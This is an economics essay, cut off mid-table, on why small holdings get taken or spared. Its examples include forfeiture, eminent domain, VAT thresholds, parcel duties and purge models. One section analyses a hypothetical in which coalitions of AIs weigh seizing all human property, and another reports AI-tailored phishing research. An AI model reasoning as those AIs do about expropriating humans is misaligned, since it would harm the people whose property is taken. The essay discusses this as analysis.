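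Suppose a lawyer charges $3,300 and wins half the time. An owner would not defend a holding worth less than $6,600. If seizing a holding costs the taker $200, every holding worth between $200 and $6,600 is an easy target. If it costs $10,000, none are, because any holding worth taking is also worth defending.

F can fall as the taker grows. A police force that seizes property every day can draft one form and reuse it ten thousand times, while each owner hires a lawyer for a single case.

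### Holdings too small to collect from

Tax authorities often exempt small traders from value-added tax, which falls on the difference between a business's sales and its purchases. New Zealand exempts firms that earn less than NZ$60,000 a year, according to *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods* (2016). In *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, Keen and Mintz (2004) derive a simple rule for setting the limit by weighing the revenue against the costs of collecting it.

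Let t be the tax due per dollar of sales, A the authority's yearly cost of dealing with one trader, and C the trader's own cost of keeping records and filing returns. Suppose a dollar does λ times as much good in the state's hands as in the trader's, with λ greater than 1. Taxing a trader with sales of z moves tz dollars to the state, for a gain of (λ − 1)tz. The authority spends A of public money, which counts λ times, and the trader spends C. The gain equals the cost when

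z = (λA + C) / [(λ − 1)t]

and the state should exempt anyone who sells less than that.

If λ is 1.2, A is $100, C is $500 and the tax is 8% of sales, the threshold is $38,750. A trader at that level would owe $3,100, about five times what he and the state together would spend on the tax's collection. Taxing him still produces no net benefit, because each dollar the state takes from him is worth only twenty cents more to the state than to him.

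A collector that cared only about its own revenue would tax anyone who owed more than $100, meaning anyone with sales above $1,250. Most of the exemption in this example therefore comes from the state's concern for the trader, and very little from its own costs. In the taking condition, that concern belongs in V. Tax thresholds show that being small can protect people, but they are poor evidence that a selfish taker would exempt as much.

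Exemptions also give owners a reason to stay small. The IMF (2015) describes "adjusters", firms that could sell more than the threshold but legally keep their sales just below it. With the numbers above, a trader who raised his sales from $38,700 to $42,000 would take in another $3,300 but pay $3,360 in tax and $500 for paperwork. He is better off having less for others to take, like the owners in Allen's study who make their assets less valuable.

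The American federal government sets similar limits on civil forfeiture, which allows police to take property they connect with a crime even if the owner has not been convicted. The Department of Justice's *Forfeiture/Seizure* guidelines generally rule out taking less than $5,000 in cash, or less than $1,000 if the authorities are prosecuting the person who had it. They also generally rule out seizing contaminated land, because cleaning it up could cost more than it would sell for.

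These limits are meant to reduce the number of federal cases so that officials can handle the rest better and faster. They are also meant to encourage state and local police to use their own forfeiture laws. A small holder can therefore still face forfeiture by state or local police, whose costs may be lower.

### Property too cheap to defend

A city that needs land for a road or a housing project can usually force the owner to sell at market value, a power called eminent domain. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, compared what Chicago paid for property in three urban renewal projects with estimates of what each property would have sold for. Roughly speaking, the owner of a $7,000 property received about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 property received what it was worth, and the owner of a $40,000 property might have received two or three times its value.

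The pattern held in all four zoning classes she studied, although its strength varied a great deal. The table gives her estimates for the cheapest and most expensive property in each class.

| Zoning class | Cheapest: market value | Cheapest: payment | Most expensive: market value | Most expensive: payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 (residential) | $6,180 | $2,920 (47%) | $35,260 | $135,000 (383%) |
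| R5 (residential) | $6,464 | $4,985 (77%) | $22,100 | $24,200 (110%) |
| C (commercial) | $7,729 | $6,340 (82%) | $28,300 | $53,700 (190%) |
| B (business) | $9,045 | $5,515 (61%) | $38,600 | $98,800 (256%) |

Munch attributes this to the cost of going to court. Any case takes a minimum number of hours, so even the cheapest lawyer is a substantial expense for an owner. The city had to use its own legal department and get at least two appraisals however little a property was worth, so in low-value cases it had more legal skill than the owner could afford. It could also deal with several similar properties in one case and rely on earlier rulings. Owners of expensive property had the advantage over the city because they could hire better lawyers than it was allowed to use.

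Chicago paid owners an average of 139% of estimated market value, but the owners of cheap property still lost money. An average can therefore be a bad guide to how safe the smallest holders are.

The evidence from New York is different. Chang (2010), in *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, examined 430 properties whose owners settled with the city between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, and about 40% received more. Many payments were below 50% or above 150% of market value, which Chang blames on inaccurate and easily biased appraisals. Compensation did not correlate with any factor he had data on.

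The difference may come partly from the choice of cases. Chang studied only settlements, where Munch expected payments to favour expensive property less strongly than in court. But Munch's theory still predicts some of this pattern in settlements, and Chang found none. Munch had warned that her result would apply only where court costs had a similar structure. The Chicago findings are therefore good evidence that fixed legal costs can make small owners worse off, but the New York findings are a reason not to assume that they usually do.

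Civil forfeiture is a clearer case because the owner often gets nothing unless he files a claim. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents owners and campaigns against forfeiture, published the fourth edition of its national study, *Policing for Profit*, in March 2026. The study reports that the median cash forfeiture across 24 states is $1,678 and that a lawyer for a straightforward case costs about $3,300. An owner with a typical amount at stake would therefore lose money by hiring a lawyer, even if he were certain to win.

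Owners are more likely to contest a seizure when more is at stake. In a sample of Indiana cases from the Institute for Justice's *Why Owners Might Fail to Contest*, the median seizure was $3,264 when the owner contested it and $1,263 when nobody did. At the federal level, the median was $25,945 for cash forfeited through the civil courts and $13,980 for cash that agencies kept without going to court.

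Most owners never contest. The Institute for Justice's *Most Owners Fail to Reach a Hearing* reports claim rates from 10% in Oregon to 24% in Michigan, although Michigan's figure excludes owners who got their property back. In Indiana, owners contested 34% of cases, a figure that includes settlements.

Some police say instead that owners don't contest seizures because they know the money came from crime or don't want to deal with the police. That is surely true of some owners, but it doesn't readily explain why larger sums attract more claims, unless people carrying larger sums are more often innocent. The type of property also matters. Owners contest 28% of vehicle seizures but only 12% of cash seizures, and the Institute for Justice's *What Is Forfeited?* suggests that this is because people need their cars and can more easily prove that they own them.

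Defending a claim also takes time and travel. More than 78% of seizures on interstate highways in Kansas involve people from other states, and the owner loses by default in nearly 80% of those cases.

Even an owner who wins can lose money. In 2021, federal agents at Atlanta's airport took $8,500 from Brian Moore. The government eventually gave it back, but by then his legal fees had reached $15,200. He owed his lawyers only about $2,800 of that, because they expected the government to pay the rest under a law that entitles successful owners to their fees. The government resisted paying, and an appeals court ruled in his favour only in August 2025. Such a law reduces L and makes seizures riskier for the taker, but it helps much less if collecting the fees takes another lawsuit.

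Seizing property can cost the police little. The Washington State Auditor's *Civil Asset Forfeiture* (2024) reviewed eight agencies, which were allowed to keep 90% of the proceeds and usually made the final decision themselves. More than half of their 865 cases involved property worth less than $2,000, and one seizure was worth $3.50. The Spokesman-Review reported that owners lost 75% of the seized property automatically because they filed no claim, filed late or missed a hearing. The eight agencies are not a representative sample of the state's police.

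Some officials told the Washington State Auditor that they often seize low-value property because those cases are easier to prove. A small dealer usually has his property in his own name, while a large trafficker may register it in someone else's. Small owners are therefore easier to take property from, as well as less likely to contest a seizure.

Lawmakers can protect small holdings by setting a minimum value for forfeiture. In 2021, Minnesota barred police from taking less than $1,500 without a court hearing in drug cases, unless they found the money near drugs and had good reason to think it had been used to buy them. Completed forfeitures of all kinds fell from 5,785 in 2020 to 3,506 in 2024, according to the Minnesota State Auditor's *Asset Forfeitures and Forfeiture Expenditures in Minnesota* (2025).

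The Minnesota State Auditor's *State Auditor Blaha Releases 2023 Asset Forfeitures and Forfeiture Expenditures Report* (2024) reports that the net value of forfeitures under $1,500 fell by 48% between 2022 and 2023, from $987,601 to $512,807. The minimum was probably not the only cause, because total net proceeds also fell, from $8.5m to $5.3m, which implies that the net value of larger forfeitures fell by about 36%.

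### Shares that cost more to record than they earn

In 1983, Congress passed a law that took some holdings because they were tiny. The federal government had earlier divided much of the land on Indian reservations into individual plots, a policy that also led to much wider losses of tribal land. When an owner died, the heirs usually became joint owners, so after a few generations one plot could have hundreds of owners.

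The Supreme Court described an extreme case in *Hodel v. Irving* (1987). A 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation in the Dakotas was worth $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year in rent, which 439 owners shared. A third of them received less than five cents a year, and the owner of the smallest share could expect one cent every 177 years. Administering the tract cost the Bureau of Indian Affairs an estimated $17,560 a year.

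The government spent about sixteen times the rent on tracking who should receive it. Leaving the owners alone cost more than taking their shares, so F in the taking condition was negative, as it was for the gap in Yudkowsky's ring of solar collectors.

Under the 1983 law, a share passed to the tribe when its owner died if it made up 2% or less of a tract and had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The heirs received nothing. All nine justices agreed that this was unconstitutional. They accepted that the government had a good reason to combine the shares, but said it could not abolish the right to pass them on without paying compensation.

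The shares were also worth more than one would expect from their income. One family in the case lost shares worth about $100, but another lost 26 shares worth about $2,700. The law tested each share separately, although a person might own small shares of many tracts.

Congress had meanwhile softened the law by measuring income over a longer period and allowing an owner to leave a small share to someone who already owned part of the same tract. In *Babbitt v. Youpee* (1997), a case over shares worth $1,239, the Court rejected that version too, by eight votes to one.

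None of these families had enough at stake to justify paying for a Supreme Court case. But a constitutional ruling applies to every similar holding, so a few plaintiffs protected thousands of other owners. The lawsuit cost the same however many owners benefited, so the cost per owner was trivial. Small shareholders with a grievance also need some way to share the cost of suing.

After settling a separate lawsuit over its management of Indian money and land, the government later set up a $1.9bn fund to buy small shares from willing owners at market value. It added a base payment of $75 to each offer, because owners whose shares were worth a few cents would otherwise have had little reason to read the paperwork.

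### When collecting becomes cheap

Small holdings can become worth taking when someone can collect many at once. The Justice Department's forfeiture guidelines give the example of twenty pieces of jewellery worth $500 each. A single piece would fall below the $1,000 minimum for personal property, but an agency might seize all twenty because together they are worth $10,000 and cost little to store.

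For decades, the United States let low-value parcels in duty-free to avoid spending more on collection than the duty would bring in. In 2016, it raised the value limit from $200 to $800. The number of exempt parcels grew from about 134 million in 2015 to 1.36 billion in 2024, as Americans bought more goods directly from foreign websites.

A larger number of parcels makes collection worthwhile only if the cost per parcel falls. If collecting $5 on a parcel costs $10, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of parcels. Suppose instead that a computer system costs $1bn a year to run, plus fifty cents for each parcel. With 134 million parcels, the government would collect $670m and spend $1,067m. With 1.36 billion parcels, it would collect $6.8bn and spend $1.68bn, so the exemption would no longer save the government money, even though the charge on each parcel is still only $5.

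President Trump ended the exemption for small parcels from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and from everywhere else that August. Revenue was one reason, but the administration also wanted to stop smugglers from using the parcels to bring in fentanyl, and American retailers complained that the exemption favoured foreign competitors. As the number of parcels grew, the exemption had begun to harm other interests as well as tax revenue.

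The government also shifted much of the collecting to carriers and foreign postal services, which had to calculate the duty and pay it. Many were not ready. The Universal Postal Union, the UN postal agency, reported that postal traffic to the United States was 81% lower on the day the exemption ended for all countries than a week earlier. In Keen and Mintz's terms, the government had kept its administrative cost (A) low by increasing the compliance cost (C). A taker who can pass on the cost of collection has less reason to spare small holdings.

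The European Union followed in July 2026, ending its customs duty exemption for parcels worth up to €150. About 4.6 billion of these parcels had arrived in 2024, roughly twice as many as the year before. The EU now charges €3 for each type of item in a parcel, until a new central data system allows customs officers to apply the normal rates.

A flat €3 charge is easy to collect because nobody has to look up the right rate for each product. It also weighs most heavily on the cheapest goods, since it is 30% of the price of a €10 item and 2% of the price of a €150 one. If every parcel in 2024 had held one type of item, the charge would have raised €13.8bn, before allowing for the buyers it would surely have put off.

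### Fraud against small targets

Criminals also have to decide which holdings are worth their time. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley distinguished between attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach and attacks that need effort for each victim. The second kind reaches far fewer people, so it is profitable only if those people have much more than average to steal. Herley used this to explain why most internet users escaped harm despite being careless about security. They were still exposed to mass fraud, but they had too little to steal to justify the effort of attacking them individually.

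AI weakens this protection by reducing the effort per victim. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If each attempt takes $20 of a criminal's time, each success must bring in at least $2,000 to break even. If software reduces the cost per attempt to ten cents, the break-even amount falls to $10, even if the victim's savings and the criminal's wealth stay the same.

An experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) suggests that the cheaper attempts need not be less effective. In a test on 101 volunteers, messages that an AI system tailored to the recipient without human help persuaded 54% to click on a link, the same as messages from human experts, while generic messages persuaded 12%. Clicking on a link doesn't mean the recipient will lose money, but getting someone to click is the step that used to require a person's effort.

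Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will change which victims criminals choose, because they make it affordable to tailor attacks to ordinary people. Previously, this was too expensive except for valuable targets. The paper's evidence comes from demonstrations, which show what criminals could do but not how often they do it.

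Reported losses do not yet show a move towards smaller thefts. In 2025, the FBI received about 22,000 complaints of internet crime that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893m, or roughly $40,000 per complaint. This was about twice the average for all complaints. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that the average payment to cryptocurrency scams rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. So far, AI may be helping criminals take more from each victim as much as it is helping them reach poorer victims.

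But complaints are a poor measure of small thefts. Someone who has lost $40 has little reason to spend an hour reporting it, just as the owner of $1,263 in Indiana had little reason to hire a lawyer. If AI made thefts of $40 much more common, the number of complaints to the FBI might hardly change.

The same technology could make small holdings cheaper to defend. If software cut the cost of contesting a forfeiture from $3,300 to $100, an owner with an even chance of winning would defend anything worth more than $200. If each seizure still cost the taker $200, every holding worth taking would also be worth defending. But if software also cut the taker's cost to $5, holdings worth between $5 and $200 would be worth taking but not worth defending.

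## Whether taking from the smallest alarms the rest

An owner who lacks the means to defend a small holding may still keep it if other owners have reason to defend it for him. They might fear that whoever robs him will rob them next. A dominant agent that depends on their work or loyalty could then lose more than it took. The term q in the taking condition represents this systemic risk. Assadi thinks this fear would protect humans even if they could do nothing for themselves.

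If a holding is small, even a slight fear of the precedent can be enough to deter others from seizing it. Suppose a coalition of AIs is deciding whether to seize all human property and divide it in proportion to what each AI already owns. If humans own 1% of all wealth, each AI would become about 1% richer. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse if the precedent would raise its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If humans own 0.01%, that threshold falls to about 0.01 percentage points.

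### Who would expect to be next

In his interview with Filan, Assadi described an economy with three kinds of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability, in which humans no longer work. If the other AIs took the humans' property, Assadi said, the A AIs would realise that they could be next. Filan doubted this because the A AIs would still be doing useful work. That would clearly distinguish them from owners who produce nothing, so they would be safe.

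Assadi again replied that useful AIs would become obsolete one day. The A AIs would then live on their savings, as the humans did, and would regret having let useful owners rob useless ones.

How much this should worry an AI depends on how much wealth it will have left when it becomes obsolete. Suppose an AI expects to spend 90% of its wealth before then, and thinks the precedent would add a 5% chance of losing the rest. Its expected loss is 0.5% of its present wealth, so it would join in seizing 1% of the economy but not 0.1%.

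Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan suggested that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade. Assadi asked why they could not upgrade humans too, and Filan thought that would be harder because human brains did not evolve to be easy to upgrade. Engineers might also run out of improvements to make. Assadi answered that fashions and ways of doing business would still change, so an AI perfect for making one popular toy might lose its job when children wanted another. This seems a much weaker threat than steady progress, since an AI that loses one job to fashion may find another.

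Filan then supposed that the best AIs did 60% of the work and could never become obsolete, while weaker AIs did the other 40%. The best AIs would have nothing to fear for themselves. But Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike if they saw humans being robbed, or at least demand higher wages. If the weaker AIs earn $40bn a year and insecurity makes them demand 5% more, the best AIs must pay them another $2bn a year. Seizing human property would then be a mistake unless it yielded more than $2bn a year.

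Filan pointed out that the best AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers, which are easier to ruin than land. He added that small, simple models may always be best for repetitive work, in which case the robbers would have to build new ones. Filan said it was unclear whether computers would stay easy to destroy once they became more valuable. Even if these threats protect the weaker AIs, they protect humans only if the weaker AIs believe that they are in the same position as humans.

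People have not shown much of this kind of foresight. Filan observed that humans do not spare pigs in the hope that AIs will one day spare humans. Assadi gave two reasons why the cases differ. First, pigs don't follow a rule against killing, so they are not part of any bargain. Second, most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that better AIs are coming. The second reason is less convincing, because people who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about how AIs might treat humans and, as Filan noted, most of them still eat meat.

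In his essay, Guive Assadi compares the AIs' reasoning to Martin Niemöller's "First they came…", about people who failed to speak up for others until nobody was left to speak for them. Niemöller, a German pastor, at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, some of them in his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others. But Niemöller learned this only after the regime had crossed a line he expected it to respect, which was too late to help its first victims.

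An AI that fears the precedent may still take part. If a thousand AIs are dividing the loot among those who join in, one that refuses will certainly lose its share and probably won't save the rule. Each might therefore join a seizure that it would rather nobody carried out. If they instead vote on the seizure, and every AI gets a share however it voted, an AI that expects to lose from the precedent has no reason to vote in favor.

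### A ruler who robs one group at a time

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studies how this kind of fear can restrain a government. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups, A and B. He falls if both resist him, but can take what he wants if only one does.

Suppose each group has an income of $10m a year, and the ruler collects $4m in ordinary revenue. He now tries to take $5m from B. Resisting costs a group $1m, whether or not it succeeds. The table gives the payoffs in millions of dollars, in the order ruler, A, B.

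| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stands aside | 9, 10, 5 | 9, 10, 4 |
| A resists | 9, 9, 5 | 0, 9, 9 |

If they play only once, A always does better by standing aside. B knows this and gives in, so the ruler gets $9m instead of the $4m he would get by leaving everyone alone.

If the game repeats every year, the ruler can go on robbing B forever. That is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour. But there is also an equilibrium in which both groups resist any seizure, whoever the victim is. If A ever deserts B, B will desert A in every later year, and the ruler will rob A instead. Helping costs A $1m now, and deserting costs it $5m a year from next year on. Let δ again be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. A helps if

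1 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least one-sixth. The ruler, who expects to fall if he robs anyone, robs nobody.

The ruler can make deserting B more attractive to A by sharing what he takes. If he offers A $2m of B's $5m, A gains $3m this year by standing aside, including the $1m it saves by not resisting. A then helps B only if δ is at least three-eighths. Owning little helps B here, because the ruler has less to offer A.

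Being weak is a disadvantage for B. A helps B because A may need B's help later. If B is so weak that the ruler could rob A even with B resisting, A gets nothing in return and the bargain collapses.

A third group, C, could restore B's protection. Suppose A and C together are strong enough to bring down the ruler. C might threaten to desert A unless A defends B, or A and C might agree to defend only each other. Either rule can be an equilibrium. If the ruler believes A and C will defend B, he never tries to take from B, and they spend nothing on defending it. But if he did try, they would save money by making an exception of B, and he may suspect this. A negligible holder like B therefore depends on whether the rule the larger owners adopt to protect themselves also covers small holders.

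Weingast applies the game to the Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, Charles II attacked the Whigs, who opposed him in Parliament, by revoking the charters of towns that elected them. The Tories went along with it. His brother James II then turned on the Tories, and they joined the Whigs in driving him out. Afterwards the two parties agreed on a written list of things no king could do, which made it much easier to recognise the next violation and react together. The Tories were next after the Whigs, as Assadi's argument would predict, but the attack on the Whigs had not alarmed them enough to act, even though the Whigs were a sizeable party.

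A ruler may gain from making himself easier to overthrow. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) examines a leader who needs supporters to win power and is tempted to cheat them once he has it. People who foresee this will not support him. He can recruit more of them by gathering them in a court where each will hear how he treats the others and where together they could bring him down. This protects even a minor supporter, because cheating him makes all the rest trust the leader less. It offers much less protection to someone whose support the leader never needed, because the court's members may not see that person's treatment as evidence of how the leader will treat them.

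### Groups that can afford to lose a member

Onlookers who can calculate exactly where a purge will stop have no reason to fear the precedent. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) analysed how such people would behave in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each person in their model has some amount of power. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the other members, who then lose all influence. Those who remain at the end divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so each wants the other survivors to have as little combined power as possible.

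Nobody can make a binding promise, so before joining a purge, a member has to consider whether the survivors will purge him next. A coalition is stable if no majority inside it could expel the rest and then be stable itself.

A group of three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then have a majority and expel the other. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part.

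If a fourth person with a power of 0.1 joins them, the other three expel him, because they have almost all the power and know that they will be stable without him. Expelling him sets no dangerous precedent, because their reason for sparing one another never applied to him. This is Filan's distinction between useful and useless owners, except that "useful" here means necessary to the balance of power.

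In a coalition with powers of 0.2, 5 and 5.1, the strongest member has slightly less than half of the total. If the member with 5 helped expel the smallest, the strongest would have 5.1 of the remaining 10.1, a majority, and could then expel the helper too. The member with 5 therefore protects the smallest, who survives with less than 2% of the power.

| Powers at the start | Who remains | Why |
|---|---|---|
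| 3, 4, 5 | Everyone | Any purge would lead to another |
| 0.1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | They are stable without the smallest |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | They have a majority, are stable, and share with less power than any other such group |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | Together they outweigh the strongest |
| 0.2, 5, 5.1 | Everyone | The smallest prevents a majority |
| 0.05, 5, 5.1 | 5.1 | The strongest already has a majority |
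| 0.2, 50, 51 | 51 | The strongest already has a majority |

Members survive because they are pivotal, meaning that their presence changes who can control the coalition. A small member may or may not be pivotal. In two of the cases, the coalition expels its strongest member, and the person with a power of 2 survives because the people with 3 and 4 give up little by having him as a partner.

In the last case, the smallest member still has 0.2, but the other two have each become ten times as strong. The gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 1, and his power can no longer make up the difference. If they had grown to 50 and 50.1 instead, he would be as safe as before, even with a much smaller share, because his safety depends on whether his power exceeds the gap between the other two.

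Small members are more valuable if nobody knows how strong the others will become. Suppose the earlier coalition of 0.1, 3, 4 and 5 divides one prize now and another later, when the strongest member's power is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 9. There is a 2% chance that it will be between 7 and 7.1, in which case he would have a majority only if the smallest member were gone. By expelling the smallest now, the member with 3 would gain about 0.2% of the first prize but lose an average of about 0.4% of the second, so he should wait.

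However, the smallest member's value as insurance and the gain from expelling him both shrink in proportion to his power. For someone with 0.01, each would be a tenth as large. Becoming less important therefore does not by itself make a member safer.

Expelling a very small member also gains the others very little. Even in the version without uncertainty, removing the member with 0.1 raises the strongest member's share only from 41.3% to 41.7%. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that members lose nothing by carrying out a purge. If each lost half a per cent of the prize, expelling the smallest member would not be worthwhile, and he would survive.

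The result should also make us cautious about arguing that other owners' fear protects the smallest. In the model, people refuse to purge when they foresee losing the next round, not because they defend a general rule against purges. If real owners follow simple rules because they cannot work out who would be next, the smallest have more protection than they do in the model.

### Making an example of a small claimant

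A stronger party may also treat a weak one harshly because others are watching. A group that asks for self-government may want very little, but if the government agrees, other groups may ask for more. Griffiths (2017) points out in *Who Counts?* that states often fight long and costly wars to keep territory of low value. The value of the land therefore explains only some refusals.

Barbara Walter, another political scientist, argues that governments are protecting their reputations. Suppose a government could satisfy a small group for $1m or spend $5m on defeating it, and twenty other groups would each want a concession worth $10m. If giving in to the first group raises each of the others' chances of getting a concession by five percentage points, it adds $10m in expected costs. Conceding then has an expected cost of $11m, so the government fights. With only two other groups, the expected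 cost would be $2m, and the government would give in.

The size of the first group's claim hardly matters in this calculation. A small group may even be at a disadvantage, because it is easier to defeat and so easier to make an example of.

Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested the idea on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She rated each government's largest concession on a scale from nothing, through reforms such as language rights, to territorial autonomy and finally independence. Governments were significantly less likely to make concessions when their countries had more ethnic groups and when more valuable land might come into dispute later.

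Her main statistical model covers 86 movements. It uses a score to determine the chances of the different outcomes, and each additional ethnic group lowers that score by an estimated 0.10 (standard error 0.05). By that estimate, a government with an even chance of conceding something would have about a 31% chance if its country had five more ethnic groups, and about 16% if it had ten more. In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, Walter (2006) argues that groups watch for such signals and decide whether to challenge a government partly based on whether it has made concessions before.

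Walter later used laboratory experiments on undergraduates and the recent histories of Indonesia and the Philippines as further evidence. In *Reputation and Civil War*, she argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to leave.

Her statistical result has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, compiled a much larger dataset of 464 movements in 120 countries and compared its data on concessions with hers. Of the 51 movements in both datasets that they could check in detail, she had recorded no concession for 59%, while they found that only 4% had received none. She had missed the Indian states created for the Nagas and the Tripuris, and even Eritrea's independence.

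Sambanis and colleagues then reran her model with their own record of concessions for the movements both studies covered. Only 35 of the 86 cases had the necessary data, but that was enough to remove the effect. They also tried a stricter version that counted only major acts of devolution and concessions that governments had largely carried out. The last column shows what each estimate implies for a government that would otherwise have an even chance of conceding something.

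| Record of concessions | Estimated effect of one more ethnic group | Standard error | Chance of any concession with ten more groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's | −0.10 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Corrected | −0.04 | 0.04 | 34% |
| Corrected, stricter version | −0.01 | 0.04 | 46% |

Neither corrected estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a concession. Sambanis and colleagues include promises that governments only partly kept, such as Mexico's 1996 agreement with the Mayans. But the stricter version excludes most of these promises and gives the weakest effect of all.

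The same models test more directly whether size matters. In all three versions, neither the claimant group's share of the country's population nor the economic or strategic value of its land had a statistically significant effect on what it received. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, so they support neither the view that small groups win concessions because governments give up little by granting them, nor the view that governments treat small groups worse.

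The reputation argument may hold under narrower conditions. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, studied ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. They found that other groups were more likely to rebel after one group won autonomy by fighting, but not after a government granted it in peacetime. This effect appeared only among groups with neither autonomy nor a place in the central government.

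Bormann and Savun use India to show how this might work. In the 1950s, Nehru's government granted new regional boundaries to language movements that rejected violence. More such demands followed, but they did not lead to organised armed conflict. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists in order to weaken her rivals, and violent movements spread through the north-east. In 1989, a leader of the Bodo rebels said that the central government negotiated only with groups that showed their force, and he listed three that had already won agreements that way.

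A holder who fights back makes his property harder to take, but he also gives the dominant agent a reason to keep fighting, since others would learn from his success. If he can get the same concession quietly, it sets a less dangerous precedent for the agent.

A dominant agent may fear both kinds of precedent. Seizing a small people's land may make other owners worry about their own, while recognising the small people's claim may lead others to bring claims. Which fear is greater depends partly on whether the onlookers mostly own property or mostly want some of the dominant agent's. Assadi's AIs are owners, so a seizure should worry them more. An empire surrounded by discontented provinces might have more to fear from recognising a claim.

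### Seizing some foreign companies and sparing others

Foreign investors in developing countries can leave, or at least stop sending money, if they think their property will be seized next. The seizures that followed the end of colonial rule are therefore a test of whether taking from a few owners alarms the rest. Stephen Kobrin, who catalogued seizures from 1960 onwards, found that most governments took certain companies or industries and left others alone. Only a small number took foreign property wholesale.

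Christopher Hajzler, who extended the record into later decades, found that oil and mining companies were especially common targets, so these governments did not single out negligible holdings. A mine is valuable and its owner cannot move it abroad, which fits the taking condition better than the idea that the smallest holdings are taken first.

A selective seizure can pay if other investors believe it is selective. Suppose a government takes a mine worth $200m, and other foreigners have $5bn invested in the country. If they demand an extra percentage point of return each year, that costs the country $50m a year, which has a present value of $500m at an interest rate of 10%. If they accept that the mine was a special case and demand only an extra tenth of a point, the present value of the cost is $50m, and the government comes out ahead. It would still lose by seizing a company worth $20m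 if investors demanded the same extra tenth of a point.

In October 1968, days after a coup, Peru's new military government seized the property of the International Petroleum Company, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company had been in a long dispute with Peru over its rights and taxes, and the government tried to persuade investors that the seizure was a unique case. In December 1969, the American-owned Southern Peru Copper agreed to develop a large new mine at Cuajone. Southern Peru Copper had its own reason to believe the government, or to act as though it did, because it risked losing the deposit by leaving it undeveloped.

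The first seizure did not remain an exception. Peru nationalised the mines of another American company, Cerro, at the beginning of 1974, and Marcona's iron mine in 1975, but Southern kept its mines. The first seizure was therefore a real warning for some investors but a false alarm for others, and in 1969 they had no reliable way to tell which group they were in.

Seizures of one kind of property may also fail to alarm the owners of another kind. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright compared seizures of foreign companies with defaults on government debt and found that the two did not usually happen in the same period. Seizures were most common in the 1970s, and the great wave of defaults came in the 1980s. Foreign banks lent heavily to developing countries while governments were taking over foreign mines and oilfields. The banks had a lot of oil exporters' money to lend, which may have made them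 less cautious than usual, but they evidently did not consider the seizures a sufficient reason to stop lending.

Peru did suffer consequences, but much of the pressure came from the American government rather than from other companies. The United States held back some loans and aid until the two countries agreed on compensation in 1974. Standard Oil had a powerful government to take up its case, and a negligible holder usually would not.

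## What happens to minority shareholders as their share falls

Like the foreign investors in Peru, minority shareholders in a family-controlled company have put money into something that somebody else runs. But company law sets out what each percentage of the shares entitles its owner to, and the stock market prices those shares, so companies offer unusually precise evidence about what happens to a weaker party as its share falls.

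### How a controller takes value

Suppose a family owns 60% of a factory and all of the firm that supplies it. If the supplier overcharges the factory by $10m, the family loses $6m as a shareholder and gains $10m as the supplier's owner. The other shareholders lose the remaining $4m. Inflated salaries, cheap loans to the family and sales of assets below market price have the same effect, and economists call all of these practices tunnelling.

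The family can also issue new shares to itself. Suppose the factory is worth $100m and has a million shares, so each is worth $100 and the minority's 40% is worth $40m. The family then buys four million new shares from the company at $10 each. The company is now worth $140m, including the $40m it received, but each share is worth only $28. The minority's stake has fallen to 8% and its value to $11.2m.

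A controller can then use a freeze-out to force the remaining shareholders to sell their shares. If the law lets the family pay half of what those shares are worth, the family gains another $5.6m and owns the whole company.

### Why a smaller minority should lose less

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, model the first kind of tunnelling. A controller who is entitled to a share a of the profits diverts a fraction s of them before paying dividends. Diverting money has a cost c, also measured as a fraction of profits, because the controller has to set up go-between companies and take legal risks. For each dollar of profit, the controller ends up with

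a(1 − s) + s − c

The controller receives its share of the dividends plus what it diverts, minus the cost of diverting it. If its share of the dividends is *a*, diverting another dollar brings in a dollar but reduces its dividends by *a* dollars. It therefore keeps diverting until the next dollar would cost 1 − *a* dollars to divert.

The cost depends on how well the law protects shareholders, which La Porta and colleagues call k. If c is ks²/2, the next dollar costs ks dollars to divert, so the controller chooses

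s = (1 − a)/k

and the minority loses a fraction s of the dividends it should have received. The table shows the results for a company with profits of $100m a year.

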